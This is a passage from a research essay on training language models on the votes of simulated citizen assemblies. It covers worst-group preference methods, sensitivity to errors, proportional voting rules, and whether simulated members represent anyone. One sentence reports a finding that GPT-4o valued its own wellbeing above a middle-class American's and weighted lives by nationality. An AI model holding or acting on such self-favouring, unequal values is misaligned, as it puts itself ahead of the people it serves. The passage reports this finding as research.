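Their alternative learns a separate reward model for each group. It finds the group that the language model currently serves worst, trains the language model toward that group's preferences, and repeats. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) use no reward models and instead give each group a weight that grows with the model's accumulated loss on that group. They trained a small model on real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and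 Japan, and their method improved the results for the worst-served country. They acknowledge that a worst-case objective may be too cautious and lower average performance. Their training targets were each country's most common answers, so people who answered differently had no influence.

One of the main difficulties with these methods is getting enough data from minority groups. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF serves the majority and minority about equally only if the minority supplies at least about 20% of the data. With less, it has too few examples to learn what the minority wants. They propose using everyone's data to learn the preferences that the groups share. These methods don't require simulated people, but a developer could instead use a language model to generate any number of minority examples. Those examples would show the preferences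 the model attributes to the minority, which may be wrong.

Worst-group training can be very sensitive to such errors. Consider a simplified version, in which the developer chooses the target that minimizes the largest distance from any group's level of support. With two groups, this is the midpoint between them. These are the targets for the majority and minority in the reversal example, where the majority's support for A is 46%:

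| Simulated minority support | Target with population weights | Target with the worst-group rule |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (no difference from the majority) | 46% | 46% |
| 55% (correct) | 47.8% | 50.5% |
| 75% (exaggerated) | 51.8% | 60.5% |

With correct answers, the rule raises the target from 47.8% to 50.5%, giving the minority the extra consideration the developer intended. Exaggerated answers add another 10 points of error under this rule, compared with 4 points under population weights. The error would still be 10 points if the minority were 1% of the population. If the model instead gives the minority the majority's views, no group appears badly served, so the rule does nothing for the minority.

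A high loss can mean either that a model serves a group badly or that the group's data are unreliable. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, showed this with a simple classification task. They used two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, and mislabeled a random 20% of the examples in one of the large groups. An algorithm that always trained on the group with the highest loss then trained only on the group with wrong labels. Its worst-group loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a method that favored groups whose data also helped the others. *DORO* (2021) reports that wrong labels barely affected ordinary training but made worst-case training much less accurate and stable. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) explains that worst-case training gives more weight to any example the model gets wrong, so it can force the model to memorize incorrect labels.

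These findings only partly apply to simulated groups, because the wrong labels in such tests were random. A language model tends to repeat the same mistake about a group, and another model can learn that mistake, which lowers its loss. Ramesh and colleagues also name the group in the prompt, so their model can learn different answers for different groups. The danger is greater when one set of preferences has to serve everybody. A group whose simulated views are exaggerated then disagrees most with the others, so its loss stays high and the training keeps giving it more weight.

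None of these experiments trained a model on simulated members of a real demographic group and then asked real members of that group about the result. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators in their larger test, but their prompts specified what the annotators preferred, so the simulation couldn't misrepresent anyone.

### Voting rules that limit the damage

Errors about individual voters don't always change a collective decision. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, simulated voters in three US elections and in a vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents chose local projects for the city to fund. They measured consistency by checking whether each pair of options came out in the same order in simulated and real ballots. Consistency averaged 84.5% in the two-way US elections but only 5.7% in the actual Aarau vote, which had many projects.

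The simulated and real winning projects matched much better than the ballots did, especially under rules designed for proportional representation. The usual rule funds the most popular project, then the next most popular, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, the consistency between simulated and real outcomes averaged 69.9%, 31.6% higher than under the usual rule.

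Equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects instead of a few expensive ones, and a longer list of winners is more likely to overlap with another long list. When Majumdar and colleagues counted the same number of winners under both rules, the advantage fell to 22.8%. They also note that cheap projects tend to win regardless of who votes, because they need little support. In one test with 80% of voters abstaining, equal shares still selected 84% of the same projects. A rule this stable will produce similar winners even if a model fills in the missing votes badly, so the results are better evidence for the rule than for the simulated voters. The researchers say they don't advocate replacing people who abstain.

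A developer could use a proportional rule to choose a list of principles for a model to follow. If the language model misjudged a group with 20% of the population, the error would misdirect only that group's 20% of the choices. This risk is much smaller than under the worst-group rule, where one exaggerated group can move the whole target. But a proportional rule can't help with a single choice between A and B, which has only one winner, and the simulated assembly consisted entirely of such choices.

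One encouraging result was that training Llama-3.1-8B on the assembly's votes visibly reduced its left-leaning political bias. Mazeika and colleagues asked various models to choose between 150 US policy proposals and plotted their preferences on a map alongside those of politicians, where most models clustered on the left. The policy proposals differed from many of the everyday events in the training questions, so the effect seems to have spread beyond the exact choices the model learned.

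However, the same Llama-3.3-70B that simulated the citizens also simulated the politicians on the map. If it simulates Republicans inaccurately, it will misplace both the target and the politicians used to judge it. Because half of the assembly's members were Democrats and half Republicans, a model trained on their votes should end up somewhere between the simulated parties even if neither resembles its real counterpart. The map is good evidence that the training changed the model's politics, but it only weakly supports the claim that they moved closer to the public's.

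### Whether simulated members represent anyone

Suppose a developer raises a group's weight from 5% to its proper 20%. Whether this gives the group's members more representation depends partly on what representation is for. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, use a definition of democratic processes that requires "a kind of equality among the participants" at an essential stage. Their criteria include whether the participants represent the affected population, whether the public can and will take part, and whether anyone holds the decision-makers to account. By this standard, the group gains nothing, because its members don't take part at either weight. The developer chose the language model, the prompt and the weights, and nobody in the group can correct what the simulated members said. Jang and colleagues also argue against letting simulated participants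 stand in for a public in policy decisions, because simulated participants are not people.

The opposing argument is that people care about outcomes as well as procedures. A pensioner who would never join an assembly may still benefit if widely used models take account of what pensioners want. Similarly, when a family decides for an unconscious patient by asking what the patient would have chosen, the patient takes no part, but an accurate answer still serves the patient better than a stranger's preferences would.

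This defense works only if the simulation is accurate. When a model assigns a group views that its members don't hold, giving the group more weight promotes those views in its name, which can be worse for the members than leaving them out. Reweighting also hides the problem, because a panel that visibly had too few pensioners now looks representative even if their simulated answers are wrong.

The objection about participation is weaker when a model represents a particular person who has agreed to it. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to stand in for specific individuals in a group decision. Such a person could read the model's answers and reject them. A demographic group can't approve or dismiss its simulated members in this way, although a sample of real members could at least report whether they agree with the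 simulated answers.

### Comparing the target with people or with the original model

A developer who rejects simulated citizens may still have no real ones to consult. Mazeika and colleagues argue that unless developers intervene, models will keep whatever values they happen to acquire in training, and some of these look bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. On this view, a simulated assembly only needs to produce better values than the ones it replaces. Ovadya and colleagues also prefer to judge organizations by how much they improve on the status quo rather than against an ideal, although they have in mind processes with real participants.

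The rise from 73.2% to 90.6% doesn't show whether the assembly passes even this easier test. Suppose the simulated majority matches the real public's majority on 80% of the test questions. The fine-tuned model could then agree with the public on 71% to 89% of them, depending on whether it disagrees with the assembly where the assembly is right or where it is wrong. For the original model, the range is 53% to 93%. If both models' disagreements are unrelated to the assembly's mistakes, training raised agreement with the public from 64% to 74%. But if the original model disagreed with the assembly mainly where the assembly was wrong, training lowered agreement with the public. An improvement is guaranteed only if the assembly matches the public on more than about 91% of the questions.

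A developer could narrow this down by asking real people a few hundred of the test questions, and their answers would also make rectification possible. The comparison should include each group whose weight increased, because a model can move closer to the public as a whole while moving away from a group within it.

Real people could also supply the target itself. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, which Ovadya and colleagues describe, a roughly representative sample of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles in a model it released. The assembly's method would also have been feasible with real people. Its 12,746 questions took 76,476 votes, which about 1,530 people could cast by answering 50 questions each. A sample of that size, ordinary for a national poll, would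 include about 15 people from a group that makes up 1% of the population.
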